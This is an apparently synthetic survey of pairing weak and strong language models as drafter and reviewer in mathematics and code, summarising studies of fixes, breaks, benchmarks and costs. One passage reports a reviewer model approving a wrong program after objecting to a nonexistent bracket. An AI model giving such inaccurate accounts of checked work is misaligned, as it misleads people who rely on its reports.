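# Weak and Strong Language Models as Drafter and Reviewer: Solve-Review, Code-Check-Improve and the Effect of Task Type

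## The two patterns and how their results are measured

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer written requests. Two such models can share a task. One, the drafter, answers it, and the other, the reviewer, reads the task and the draft and usually writes the final answer. This arrangement is called solve-review when the task is a reasoning problem, such as competition mathematics. The counterpart in programming is code-check-improve, in which one model writes a program, a model reads it or a computer runs it as a check, and a model then revises it. The idea borrows from peer review and from code review in software teams. Because the two models rarely have equal ability, a practical question is whether the weaker one should draft and the stronger one review, or the reverse.

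*Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, studies teams that mix strong and weak models. It uses the names solve-review and code-check-improve for two set-ups in a supplementary experiment. In solve-review, the weak model tries the problem and the strong one reviews and corrects its work. In code-check-improve, one model writes code and another checks and improves it, but the description doesn't specify which role the strong model takes. In the study's main experiments, one model supplies an outline before the other solves the problem, so those results are not direct evidence about review. Neither name is standard. Most researchers just call the process review, and call the drafter a generator, a writer or a solver.

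### A mathematics problem, step by step

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, ran solve-review in close to its simplest form. One of their problems is to count the natural numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. Only squares of primes have exactly three, so the answer is the number of primes whose square is below 1,000. There are eleven such primes, the largest of which is 31.

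The drafter receives the problem and an instruction to write a complete solution with one final answer in a box. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, found the right idea but stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10.

The reviewer, here Qwen3-8B from Alibaba, then receives the problem and the whole draft, with a warning that the draft may be correct or incorrect. It must check the reasoning and calculations, keep the draft if it is right, correct it if it is wrong, and in both cases return a full solution with a boxed answer. A program extracts the boxed answer and compares it with the reference answer. The process runs once, with no discussion between the models.

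In this case the review failed. Qwen3-8B wrote down the correct bound of 31, but then copied the draft's list, which ended at 29, and also answered 10. Working alone, it had answered 11. The draft had led the reviewer to repeat its mistake, an effect known as anchoring. Zhang and Shrestha could see this only because they collected an answer to every question from each model alone as well as from the review.

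### A programming problem, step by step

The same procedure applies to code almost unchanged if the reviewer only reads the program. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the writer received a programming-contest problem and wrote a complete Python program. The reviewer received the problem and the program, looked for bugs, faulty logic, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, and returned either the original or an improved version. This is static review because the reviewer could not run anything, much like a colleague inspecting code before any automated tests run. Hidden tests were then used to check whether the final program was correct.

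Programs also allow a check that most word problems do not: somebody can run them. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, set out that version in stages:

1. A code model reads the specification and writes a program.
2. The computer runs the program on a set of unit tests, which are small checks with known correct outputs. If it passes them all, the work is over.
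3. If it fails, the system collects the error message, or an input on which the program gave the wrong output.
4. A feedback model reads the specification, the program and the error, and explains in words what went wrong.
5. The code model writes a repaired program with that explanation in front of it.

The feedback model may be a different and stronger model than the one that writes the code. In some of their experiments it was.

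Olausson and colleagues used the full set of tests both to decide which programs need repair and to score the result, so a correct program never reaches the repair stage and the second model cannot spoil it. This matters for any comparison with static review, where the reviewer must work out for itself which drafts are wrong and may spoil a correct one. Miller (2026), in *Review Beats Planning*, tested an intermediate variant that runs the program only on the few examples visible in the task description and allows up to three retries. A larger hidden set decides the score, so a draft can pass the visible examples and still be wrong.

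### What the reviewer may do

In the runs by Zhang and Shrestha and by Xiang and colleagues, the reviewer rewrites the draft, and its output is the final answer. This gives the reviewer the most influence over the result, since it can rescue a very poor draft but also discard a good one.

In other systems, the reviewer only comments, and the drafter makes the revisions. In Miller's basic pipeline, a code model writes a program, a reasoning model reviews it for bugs, and the code model makes one pass of corrections if the review found any. This takes two or three model calls. *Re4* (2025), a system for scientific computing, runs the code automatically and gives the reviewer a report of outputs, warnings and errors. The reviewer returns "Accept" or "Revise" with a list of comments, and the programming model acts on them. A comment helps only if the drafter uses it. In *Precise but Uncoupled*,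 a study of mathematics tasks, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded whether a criticism was right, whether the next answer changed after it, and whether the change solved the problem.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) scored only the reviewers' comments. The reviewers listed defects in 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors, and their score was F1, a single number that combines the share of reported defects that are real with the share of planted errors found. The experiment had no repair step, so this score measures detection but not how many final answers a review would have corrected.

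A reviewer may also only accept or reject answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), the solver tries again after each rejection, up to ten times. The final answer is always the solver's own, so the reviewer cannot contribute a solution the solver would never have found.

All of these differ from a selector, a procedure that picks one of two answers written independently by two models.

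### The two orders

"Stronger" and "weaker" refer to each model's accuracy on the given task when it works alone. Size, price and reputation are poor substitutes for this measure. Miller paired a specialist code model with a larger general reasoning model, and the specialist was the weaker model even on the programming benchmark HumanEval+, where it solved 78.0% of the problems alone and the generalist solved 84.1%. The ranking can also change between tasks. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, two copies of a small Qwen model outscored two copies of a small Llama model in mathematics but did far worse in code, though each task had only 50 problems.

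In the first order, the weaker model drafts and the stronger one reviews. Xiang and colleagues ran this with Codex GPT-5.5 as writer and Claude Opus 4.7 as reviewer, since Claude scored higher alone on their problems (91.4% against 71.6%), and then swapped the roles. In LeadDev's *Your AI coding agents might need an org chart*, Xiang compared the first order to a principal engineer checking a junior colleague's work, and the second to a junior in charge of rewriting the principal's code. Many studies add a control in which a model reviews its own draft, which shows how much a second pass changes the results without a second model.

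Draft-and-review is easily confused with weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, because both are described in terms of weak and strong models. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model on labels produced by a weak model to find out whether it ends up better than the weak model. The trained model then answers alone. In a draft-and-review pair, the reviewer reads the draft as part of its input, but neither model is changed, so the draft has no effect on the next task.

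### Fixes, breaks and gains

Suppose there are 100 tasks. The drafter alone gets 60 right and the reviewer, the stronger model, gets 80 right alone, a capability gap of 20 points. During review the stronger model turns 22 wrong drafts right (fixes) and 5 right drafts wrong (breaks). The pair finishes with

60 + 22 − 5 = 77.

The gain over the drafter is 77 − 60 = 17 points, and the gain over the stronger model is 77 − 80 = −3 points. Sending all 100 tasks straight to the stronger model would therefore have produced three more correct answers than having it review the drafter's work.

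Zhang and Shrestha state that when the stronger model reviews, the gain over the drafter equals the capability gap plus the gain over the stronger model (17 = 20 − 3). A wide gap can therefore produce a large gain over the drafter even when the reviewed result is worse than the stronger model's result alone. When the weaker model reviews, the drafter is the stronger model, so the two gains are the same.

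Exchanging the roles also changes the mix of drafts the reviewer receives, from 40 wrong and 60 right to 20 wrong and 80 right. If it broke right drafts at the same rate as in the example, 5 in 60, it would break six or seven of the 80 and would have to fix a third of the wrong ones just to get back to 80 right answers.

Zhang and Shrestha use "headroom" for the gain over the stronger model that a perfect selector would achieve by choosing the better of the two models' solutions to each task. Suppose that, working separately, both models solve the same 52 of the 100 tasks, only the stronger solves 28, only the weaker solves 8, and neither solves 12. The stronger model alone scores 80 and a perfect selector would score 88, so the headroom is 8 points. A reviewer that rewrites solutions can in principle exceed 88 by solving some of the last 12 tasks.

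A model's solo accuracy is not enough to predict how well it will review. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) applies the same sum of drafts, fixes and breaks to two reviewers that each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. Both reviewed the same drafts, of which 786 were right. Haiku-4-5 made 98 fixes and 122 breaks, which lowered the total to 762. GPT-5.4-mini made 93 fixes but only 66 breaks, which raised the total to 813, above both the drafts' score and its own solo score. Most of the difference came from how often each reviewer changed a right answer to a wrong one.

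In a small sample, fixes can outnumber breaks by chance. If review made no difference on average, the two would be equally likely. McNemar's test, which Xiang and colleagues applied, computes how often chance would then produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For 22 fixes and 5 breaks, the probability is about 0.0015, so the example's gain over the drafter is very unlikely to be luck. Testing the 3-point shortfall against the stronger model alone requires knowing on which tasks its results differed from the pair's.

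For designs in which the reviewer accepts or rejects answers, Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy. If the solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the reviewer accepts 54 of those and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, then 82% of the 66 accepted answers are correct and the verifier gain is 22 points. Verifier gain approximates the improvement from unlimited retries. With only a few retries, the improvement is usually smaller.

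### Correction burden

The work of correcting a draft is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues describe better drafts as "reducing the correction burden on strong agents" but don't quantify that burden, and the field has no standard measure of it. Broadly, the burden includes the wrong drafts that need repair, the right drafts that the reviewer must recognise and leave alone, and the added time, money and tokens (the words or pieces of words that models read and write). Each study measures some of these.

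| Study | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Fixes, breaks, dollars and seconds per task, and extra dollars per net fix (fixes minus breaks) |
| Bui and Mai | Wrong answers repaired and right answers spoiled |
| Wang and colleagues | Rounds of guidance, and the share of problems that go from wrong to right |
| Olausson and colleagues | Programs sampled, including repairs; in a second analysis, tokens |
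| Yang and colleagues | Calls to the answer checker per problem, and tokens per additional problem solved |
| Zhang and Shrestha | Model size multiplied by tokens read and written |

These figures cannot be converted into one another. Dollars per net fix depends on prices at the time and is meaningless when breaks outnumber fixes. Counting rounds of guidance leaves out the length of each round. Zhang and Shrestha's formula avoids prices by measuring a call as N × (tokens in + tokens out), where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Suppose a drafter with 8 billion parameters reads a 200-token task and writes 600 tokens. A reviewer with 32 billion parameters then reads the task and the draft, 800 tokens in total, and writes 600. With N in billions, the draft comes to 6,400 units and the review to 44,800, for a total of 51,200. The larger model alone, reading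 200 tokens and writing 600, would come to 25,600. Even a draft from a small model gives the larger model more to read. The formula counts reading and writing equally, although writing usually costs more per token, so Zhang and Shrestha repeated their comparison with written tokens given four times the weight.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a small number of public test sets.

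- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic.
- MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, has 12,500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty, each with a boxed final answer.
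- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects and is a harder successor to the older MMLU.
- GPQA has multiple-choice science questions at graduate level that are difficult to answer with a web search.
- Humanity's Last Exam collects very difficult questions from specialists in many fields.
- HumanEval asks for 164 short Python functions and describes each in detail, with examples.
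- MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Python Problems, has simple programming tasks, often with only a one-line description.
- LiveCodeBench gathers recent contest problems with their release dates, so that researchers can leave out any that a model may have seen in training.
- BigCodeBench has practical Python tasks that call on a wide range of software libraries.

Miller used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions with many more hidden tests per problem.

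Scoring is automatic, which makes it consistent but also affects what counts as a fix. In mathematics, a solution with faulty reasoning counts as correct if its final answer matches, a problem that Cobbe and colleagues had already noted. In code, a program must pass every test, and trivial details can decide the result. One fix that Xiang and colleagues inspected left an already correct algorithm unchanged and only removed formatting marks around the program so that the grader could read it.

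## The view that a capable reviewer repairs weaker drafts

The simplest reason to add a reviewer is that it can catch mistakes the drafter missed. If the reviewer is also the stronger model, it should be able to turn the weaker model's draft into a good answer. This view assumes that correcting a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. The drafter has to get every step right, while the reviewer starts from a complete attempt and may need to change only one line.

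*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) gives an example of review working well. Anthropic's Claude Haiku reviewed a faulty function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced the input (35, 21) to the next step, (14, 21), and found that every later step would repeat those two numbers. Its proposed fix moved the remainder from the first position to the second. The corrected function returned 7, the right answer, and passed its tests.

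### From self-correction to a stronger critic

The early experiments used one model in both roles. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it, up to four times. This worked well on open-ended tasks. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given keywords, its score rose from 15% to 45%. Specific criticism also worked better than generic criticism. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a text, it scored 43.2 with specific comments and 31.2 with generic ones.

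The same procedure barely helped in mathematics, raising GPT-4's score on grade-school word problems from 92.9% to 93.1%. The difficulty was in detecting errors. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good for 94% of the problems. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points. The model could therefore correct some of the errors it had failed to detect.

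*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to programs. The models explained their own code line by line, as in rubber duck debugging, and then revised it. In most experiments they also received the results of running the code, which mattered a great deal.

Olausson and colleagues then compared self-repair with using the same effort to generate fresh programs, and found that repair was often not worthwhile. On APPS, a collection of programming-contest problems, GPT-4 did slightly better with ten programs and one repair of each than with 20 fresh programs, but slightly worse with two programs and ten repairs of each than with 22 fresh programs. Starting with a varied set of drafts helped more than repeatedly repairing a bad one.

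One experiment tested the suspicion that the weak point was the explanation of what had gone wrong. A stronger model wrote the explanation, and the weaker model still wrote the repair. On HumanEval, 9.1% of Code Llama's repairs passed the tests when it explained its own errors, compared with 20.1% when GPT-3.5 explained them and 39.3% when GPT-4 did. On APPS, GPT-4's explanations raised GPT-3.5's repair success rate from 4.7% to 11.5%, about the same as GPT-4's rate when it repaired its own programs (10.8%). This last comparison is rough because GPT-4's programs were different and may have been harder or easier to repair.

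Even GPT-4 explained the errors in its own code less well than people did. Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 people, nearly all graduate students, to explain the errors in 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time with the human explanations and 33.3% with its own. Of the 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and 7 of the humans' were obviously inaccurate. Some of the human explanations expressed uncertainty, but none of GPT-4's did.

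This is good evidence that a better critic produces more fixes, but it is limited. The critic received only failed programs, so it could not break a correct one, and the gains were measured against the weaker model's own attempts, not the stronger model's.

### Claude and Codex as each other's reviewers

Xiang and colleagues removed the tests and let the reviewer write the final program. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, all published after both models' training data ended. Each model worked alone, reviewed the other's drafts and reviewed its own, for a total of six conditions. The reviewer made one pass over each draft, reading the code without running it, and both models ran at their high reasoning setting.

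| Writer | Reviewer | Solved, of 116 | Pass rate | Fixes | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 83 | 71.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 104 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7 | none | 106 | 91.4% | – | – |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 106 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

The second row of the table is the strongest evidence for the view. GPT-5.5 left 33 problems unsolved, and Opus repaired 26 of them (79%). Opus spoiled 5 of the 83 correct drafts (6%), so its review raised the share of problems solved by 18.1 points. The probability of a split as uneven as 26 to 5 arising by chance is about 0.001, after correction for the number of comparisons in the study.

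The strength of the reviewer explains only part of this improvement. GPT-5.5 gained 15 problems by reviewing its own drafts and 21 when Opus reviewed them, so a second pass by the same model was enough for most of the gain. The six-problem difference is too small to be sure of. Even if Opus's review had solved every problem that self-review solved plus six more, the probability of such a result by chance would be about 0.03 before any correction.

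In the reverse order, with GPT-5.5 reviewing Opus's drafts, review lowered the pass rate by 8.6 points. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of the 10 failed drafts but broke 13 of the 106 correct ones. This loss is also statistically significant after correction, though only just (p = 0.046). Part of the reason is that Opus left few failed drafts to fix and many correct ones that could be broken. But GPT-5.5 also broke a larger share of Opus's correct drafts (12%) than of its own (7%).

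The two mixed orders do not differ significantly. Thirteen problems were solved only when Opus reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, and 5 only when GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's (corrected p = 0.14). The experiment shows that Opus's review improved GPT-5.5's drafts and that GPT-5.5's review damaged Opus's, but it doesn't establish which order gives better final programs.

Xiang and colleagues read some of the programs that reviewers had changed. A complete rewrite can break a working draft or fix a faulty one. In one program, Opus had correctly found the median of a moving window with a sorted list. GPT-5.5 replaced the list with a heap, and the new program failed. In another, GPT-5.5 replaced an incorrect counting method in Opus's draft with a correct algorithm.

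They suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to start again when it's uncertain, while Opus tends to keep the draft's structure and repair one detail. This may be right, but they give little evidence for it. They did not count rewrites. The repair they cite as typical of Opus, to a data structure called a segment tree, appears in their list of cases as GPT-5.5's review of its own draft. They also note that their instructions may have encouraged rewriting, because the reviewer always had to return a full program and never had to decide first whether the draft needed changing.

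Farrag's experiment did include that decision. Six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, judged whether short Python and Java programs were correct, then explained each rejection and proposed a fix. They accepted only 0.8% of the faulty programs. When they rejected a faulty program, the fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the problems with the most thorough tests. They wrongly rejected 5.9% of the correct programs. On these figures, a batch of 100 programs with 10 faulty ones would yield about nine good fixes and five false alarms. Some of the unnecessary edits that followed false alarms broke the program.

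These reviewers look much better than older ones. Jin and Chen, whose study Farrag was repeating, had found that models asked for an explanation and a fix rejected 60.7% of correct programs on average. With the same scoring, Farrag's six models rejected 20.3%. Much of the gap between 20.3% and 5.9% came from faults in the benchmark. Some programs labelled correct were actually wrong, so reviewers lost marks for rightly rejecting them, and the released checking code for one test set never ran its tests.

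However, the programs in Farrag's experiment were short, and their errors were planted in otherwise sound code. A model that fails a hard contest problem may have chosen the wrong method altogether, in which case correcting a single line won't fix the program. The 93.1% therefore probably overestimates how often a reviewer can fix a weaker model's own failures.

### Review compared with planning

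A strong model could also help before the draft exists, by planning it. Miller compared planning with reviewing, using the same two models for both: the code specialist Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and the generalist Qwen3-32B. In plan-then-code, the generalist described an algorithm and the likely edge cases, and the specialist wrote the program from that description. This solved 75.6% of HumanEval+, slightly less than the 78.0% the specialist solved alone. Review-then-fix, in which the specialist corrected its draft after the generalist reviewed it, solved 87.8%.

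Miller found 15 problems that the specialist solved alone but failed with a plan, and the causes were mundane. In seven of them, the plan recommended a library function and the specialist used it without importing it. In another, the task contained a deliberately misspelled input name, the planner corrected it, and the program no longer matched the tests. Unlike a reviewer, which can point to a particular line in a finished program, a planner has to anticipate problems in unwritten code.

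The pair's 87.8% is also higher than the 84.1% that the generalist scored alone, but the comparison is uneven because Miller turned on the generalist's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, only for reviewing. With thinking on, the generalist might have matched the pair on its own.

The gain was also much smaller on the other benchmark, MBPP+, which has very short task descriptions. Review raised the score there from 67.5% to 69.8%, or nine more problems out of 378. Miller attributes this to the short descriptions, because a reviewer needs enough detail about what a program should do to identify its errors. That is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. When Miller had the generalist write extra examples and edge cases for each task before reviewing, the MBPP+ score stayed at 69.8%, so the reviewer could not make up for the missing detail by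 generating its own.

A model can ignore a reviewer that comments on its work instead of rewriting it, which may be why a weaker reviewer does not always do harm. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that scored 40.0% alone on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, criticised the work of a model that scored 71.67%. The stronger model then revised its own answers and reached 75.0%. The gain was only two problems out of 60, but Opus's score fell when GPT-5.5 rewrote its programs.

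### When the models swap roles

*PairCoder* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts pair programming, in which one person (the driver) types while another (the navigator) watches for mistakes. The driver model writes a program, and the navigator model either approves it or asks for changes. If the navigator asks for changes several times in a row, the models swap roles. Swapping after two consecutive requests worked best.

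The researchers tested 13 models on HumanEval, in nearly every combination. The results with GPT-4 as the first navigator appear to show that a strong reviewer greatly improves weaker drafts. Code Llama solved 37.8% of the problems alone, and 88.3% when it began as driver with GPT-4 as navigator. In the same setup, GPT-3.5 rose from 69.5% to 90.0%. Both pairs did better than GPT-4 alone, which solved 86.6%.

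These figures are hard to interpret because the models swap roles. A weak driver quickly draws complaints, and after two of them GPT-4 becomes the driver and writes the program itself. The results do not separate problems that Code Llama solved with GPT-4's advice from problems that GPT-4 solved itself. One finding points to GPT-4 solving the problems itself. When the models had to wait ten rounds before swapping, accuracy fell close to that of a single model, because a driver that was making no progress kept the role. If advice alone could repair weak drafts, ten rounds of it should have helped more than that.

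Advice still had some value. Results also improved when the drafter and reviewer were copies of the same model and differed only in their instructions. Two copies of GPT-3.5 reached 81.2%. Two copies of GPT-4 reached 91.0%, the highest score of any combination, so GPT-4 did no better with a weaker model's draft than with its own.

Some of the published conversations show that a navigator can approve a wrong program. In one task, the program is given the number of carrots a rabbit has eaten, the number it still needs and the number in stock, and must return the total eaten and the number left over. GPT-3.5 played both driver and navigator. Its first program was wrong for the case in which the carrots run out. The navigator complained about an extra bracket that was not there, the driver returned the same program unchanged, and the navigator approved it. The paper presents this as a success,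 but the approved program fails an example in the task description. When the rabbit has eaten 2 carrots, needs 11 more and finds 5, the correct answer is 7 eaten and none left, but the program gives 18.

### What running the program adds

Running that program on the examples in its task description would have exposed the error at once. In their self-debugging experiments, Chen and colleagues measured how much such a check helps by running the same method with and without test results, on C++ to Python translation (the TransCoder problems) and on MBPP. In both versions, the model explained its code before revising it.

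| Task and model | First draft | Revised without running | Revised with test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder, Codex | 80.4% | 83.9% | 92.5% |
| TransCoder, GPT-3.5 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 92.7% |
| TransCoder, GPT-4 | 77.3% | 78.0% | 90.4% |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 68.2% | 74.2% |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8% | 76.0% | 80.4% |

(The Codex in this table is an OpenAI model from 2022, not the GPT-5.5 agent that Xiang and colleagues tested.)

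Test results at least doubled the improvement from revision in every case. GPT-4 gained less than one point on TransCoder by reading its own code and 13 points when it could see which tests had failed. Without test results, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were usually overconfident in their first drafts and left them unchanged. The TransCoder figures are inflated because the model saw all ten tests that decided its score and revised only programs that had failed at least one. On MBPP it saw one test out of three, which is closer to real use. The gains there were smaller for Codex and GPT-4 but larger for GPT-3.5.

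Running a program shows the reviewer whether a draft is wrong and gives a clue to the reason. Which of these helped more depended on the model. On TransCoder, Codex got most of its improvement from being told only that the program was wrong, which raised its score from 80.4% to 89.3%. GPT-4 reached only 80.9% that way and needed the details of the failed tests to go much higher. Knowing which drafts are wrong also protects the correct ones. When Codex had to judge its MBPP programs by itself and give no explanation, its score fell from 61.4% to 57.6%, so it must have broken more programs than it fixed.

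Tests add less after a good reviewer has read the code. In Miller's work, review by reading solved 16 more HumanEval+ problems, and adding retries on the visible examples solved another four, raising the score from 87.8% to 90.2%. Miller did not test the retries without the review, so it's unclear how many of those 16 problems the retries alone would have solved.

More recent evidence suggests that capable models sometimes gain almost nothing from running code. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, models that can search files, edit them and run commands. The agents had to repair 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a set of reported problems in open-source Python projects. Each agent tried every bug several times under different rules, from free use of tests to a ban on running the project's code. For the two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet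 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, the ban lowered the share of bugs repaired by only 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The main reason seems to be the tests that the agents ran. In 81% to 100% of the commercial agents' failed repairs, the code passed the agent's own tests but then failed the official ones. An agent that has misunderstood a bug is likely to choose tests based on the same misunderstanding. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out more generally that test feedback cannot prompt a correction when every visible test passes, even if the program violates a hidden requirement. The agents also needed less help than the models of 2023. In 54% to 66% of cases, they made a single edit and never revised it, whatever the rules.

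The source of the tests could explain why the two sets of results differ. Chen and colleagues supplied tests with known correct answers, so the test results gave the model new information. Tests that a model chooses for itself often confirm its existing assumptions. The experiments of Lin and colleagues did not involve a second model, so they do not show whether a different model would choose better tests than the drafter does.

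A good reviewer is still needed even when the tests are good. In the experiment by Olausson and colleagues, Code Llama always received the same kind of error message, but its repairs were four times as successful when GPT-4 explained the error as when Code Llama explained it. Tests are better than most reviewers at detecting that a program is wrong, but working out why still depends on the ability of whoever reads the result.

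### When the weaker model knows the subject

A small model may have acquired specialised knowledge through training that a large general model lacks, so its draft can contain something the reviewer could not have produced. Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system around this possibility in *Synergistic Weak-Strong Collaboration by Aligning Preferences*. The drafter was Llama-3-8B, a small model they could retrain. The reviewer was a model they could use but not alter, GPT-4 for two of the tasks and GPT-3.5 for the third.

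They first trained the drafter on questions from the subject with correct answers. Then they trained it to be a useful partner:

1. The general model answers a training question alone.
2. It answers the same question again after reading the small model's draft and reasoning.
3. A judge, which is another copy of the general model, scores both answers for sound reasoning and agreement with the correct answer.
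4. If the draft led to a better score, it counts as a good example. If not, it counts as a bad one.
5. Further training makes the small model more likely to write drafts like the good examples and less likely to write drafts like the bad ones.

The drafter therefore learns to write drafts that help the reviewer, which may not be the ones that would score best on their own. Drafts that included reasoning helped more than answers alone, especially on the counterfactual and ethics tasks.

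| Task | Drafter alone, after subject training | General model alone, reasoning step by step | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about imaginary situations | 69.7% | 57.4% | 75.9% |
| Medical exam questions | 73.1% | 71.8% | 75.1% |
| Judging the safety of dialogue | 64.3% | 39.0% | 68.3% |

The pair beat both of its members on all three tasks, by 2 to 6 points over the better one, which supports the claim that a reviewer can add something of its own. But after its subject training, the small model was the more accurate of the two on every task, so the result does not show a strong model repairing a weak draft. Jiao and colleagues call the small model weak because of its size and general ability. By task accuracy, the pair had a stronger drafter and a weaker reviewer, the same order that led to an 8.6-point loss in Xiang and colleagues' work.

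The difference may be that the general model had a skill the specialist lacked, whereas GPT-5.5 had no obvious advantage over Opus on contest problems. Some of the gain may also have come from the partner training, which the drafter in the pair had gone through and the drafter working alone had not. Without a solo score for the fully trained drafter, it's impossible to say how much the reviewer contributed.

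### Claude without a partner

The main problem for this view is that the reviewer did better working alone. In the experiment that best supports the view, Opus's review raised GPT-5.5's drafts to 89.7%, but Opus alone solved 91.4% of the same problems at about half the cost per problem. No condition with a reviewer beat that score, and only Opus reviewing its own work matched it, fixing three solutions and breaking three others.

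A difference of two problems in 116 does not show that reading GPT-5.5's drafts made Opus worse, but it gives no sign that the drafts helped either. Anyone who can use Opus as a reviewer can usually ask it to write the program instead. Xiang and colleagues accept this and advise developers to use Opus alone when they have the choice, and to add a review by Opus when GPT-5.5 has to be the writer.

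## The view that the gain is the stronger model's own ability

Opus's review helped GPT-5.5 a great deal, but the pair still did slightly worse than Opus alone. Zhang and Shrestha argue that this usually happens when a stronger model reviews a weaker one. In their view, the gain over the drafter combines verification, meaning accuracy beyond what either model reaches alone, with capability transfer, in which a strong reviewer supplies answers it could have given without seeing a draft. If all of the gain is transfer, the drafter adds cost without any benefit.

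### How a large gain can hide a loss

When the stronger model reviews the weaker model's draft, the gain over the drafter alone equals the capability gap between the two models plus the gain over the stronger model alone. This second gain can be negative, meaning that the pair does worse than the stronger model would by itself.

Zhang and Shrestha's main example comes from competition mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B solved 40.9% of the problems alone and Qwen3-8B solved 80.6%, a gap of 39.6 points (calculated before rounding). When Qwen reviewed Llama's solutions, the final answers scored 33.2 points higher than Llama alone and 6.4 points lower than Qwen alone. In Xiang and colleagues' results, Opus alone scored 19.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 alone. When Opus reviewed GPT-5.5's work, the final score was 18.1 points above GPT-5.5's and 1.7 points below Opus's own.

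If Qwen had solved every problem from scratch, it would have scored 39.6 points higher than Llama. The gain when it reviewed Llama's solutions was smaller, at 33 points, so that gain alone is no evidence that the reviewing worked.

Many studies nevertheless use the drafter as their only reference. The verifier gain of Lu and colleagues, for example, does not account for the verifier's own accuracy on the same problems, so a verifier could score well just by solving each problem and accepting the answers that match its own. The drafter is the right reference when it is the stronger model. Zhang and Shrestha mention such a case, in which Lifshitz and colleagues improved a stronger model's results by having several weaker ones choose among its answers.

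### Forty-eight pairs in both orders

To find out how often review beats the stronger model, Zhang and Shrestha tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, and most came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The questions covered four domains:

- 2,500 mathematics problems from the three hardest levels of MATH
- 2,500 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro
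- 832 programming tasks from BigCodeBench
- 901 reasoning questions, mostly on logic and reading comprehension, with some from GPQA

A program graded every answer, so no model's opinion affected the scores.

In each domain, the researchers sorted the models by accuracy into strong, middle and weak tiers. They chose 12 pairs from the possible combinations of tiers, including some in which the weaker model solved many questions that the stronger one missed and some in which it solved few. The accuracy gap between paired models ranged from 0.5 to 39.6 points. Each model in a pair served as both drafter and reviewer, for a total of 96 combinations.

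The models always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so each gave one fixed answer per question. The researchers turned off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, and the reviewer made a single pass without running code.

For each combination, Zhang and Shrestha used 95% confidence intervals to decide whether the final answers were better or worse than each model's own.

| Result of the review | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
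|---|---|---|
| Worse than the drafter | 1 | 22 |
| No clear difference from the drafter | 5 | 18 |
| Better than the drafter but worse than the stronger model | 22 | – |
| Better than the drafter and level with the stronger model | 19 | – |
| Better than the stronger model | 1 | 8 |

(The two rows with dashes cannot occur when the weaker model reviews, because the drafter is then the stronger model.)

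By the usual measure, improvement over the drafter, the stronger reviewers succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, but only one of them beat its own solo score. On average, the final answers were less accurate than the stronger model's solo answers, by 3.1 points when the stronger model reviewed and by 1.6 points when the weaker model did. No single model was responsible for these losses, since both remained when Zhang and Shrestha left out each of the 12 models in turn.

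Some of the nine successes, all in mathematics and knowledge, may be due to chance. Even if review never made a difference, about two of the 96 combinations would appear to beat the stronger model. The count also depends on the choice of pairs. The researchers deliberately chose pairs with a wide range of gaps in ability, so a developer who pairs only models of similar ability might see a different success rate.

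Review did worse relative to the stronger model alone as the gap between the two models widened. Each additional 10 points of gap went with a relative result 1.8 points lower when the stronger model reviewed and 1.5 points lower when the weaker one did. For stronger reviewers, the gain over the drafter therefore rose by 10 − 1.8 = 8.2 points for every 10 points of gap. Pairs with the largest gain over the drafter, which is the usual measure, thus tend to lose the most compared with a single call to the stronger model.

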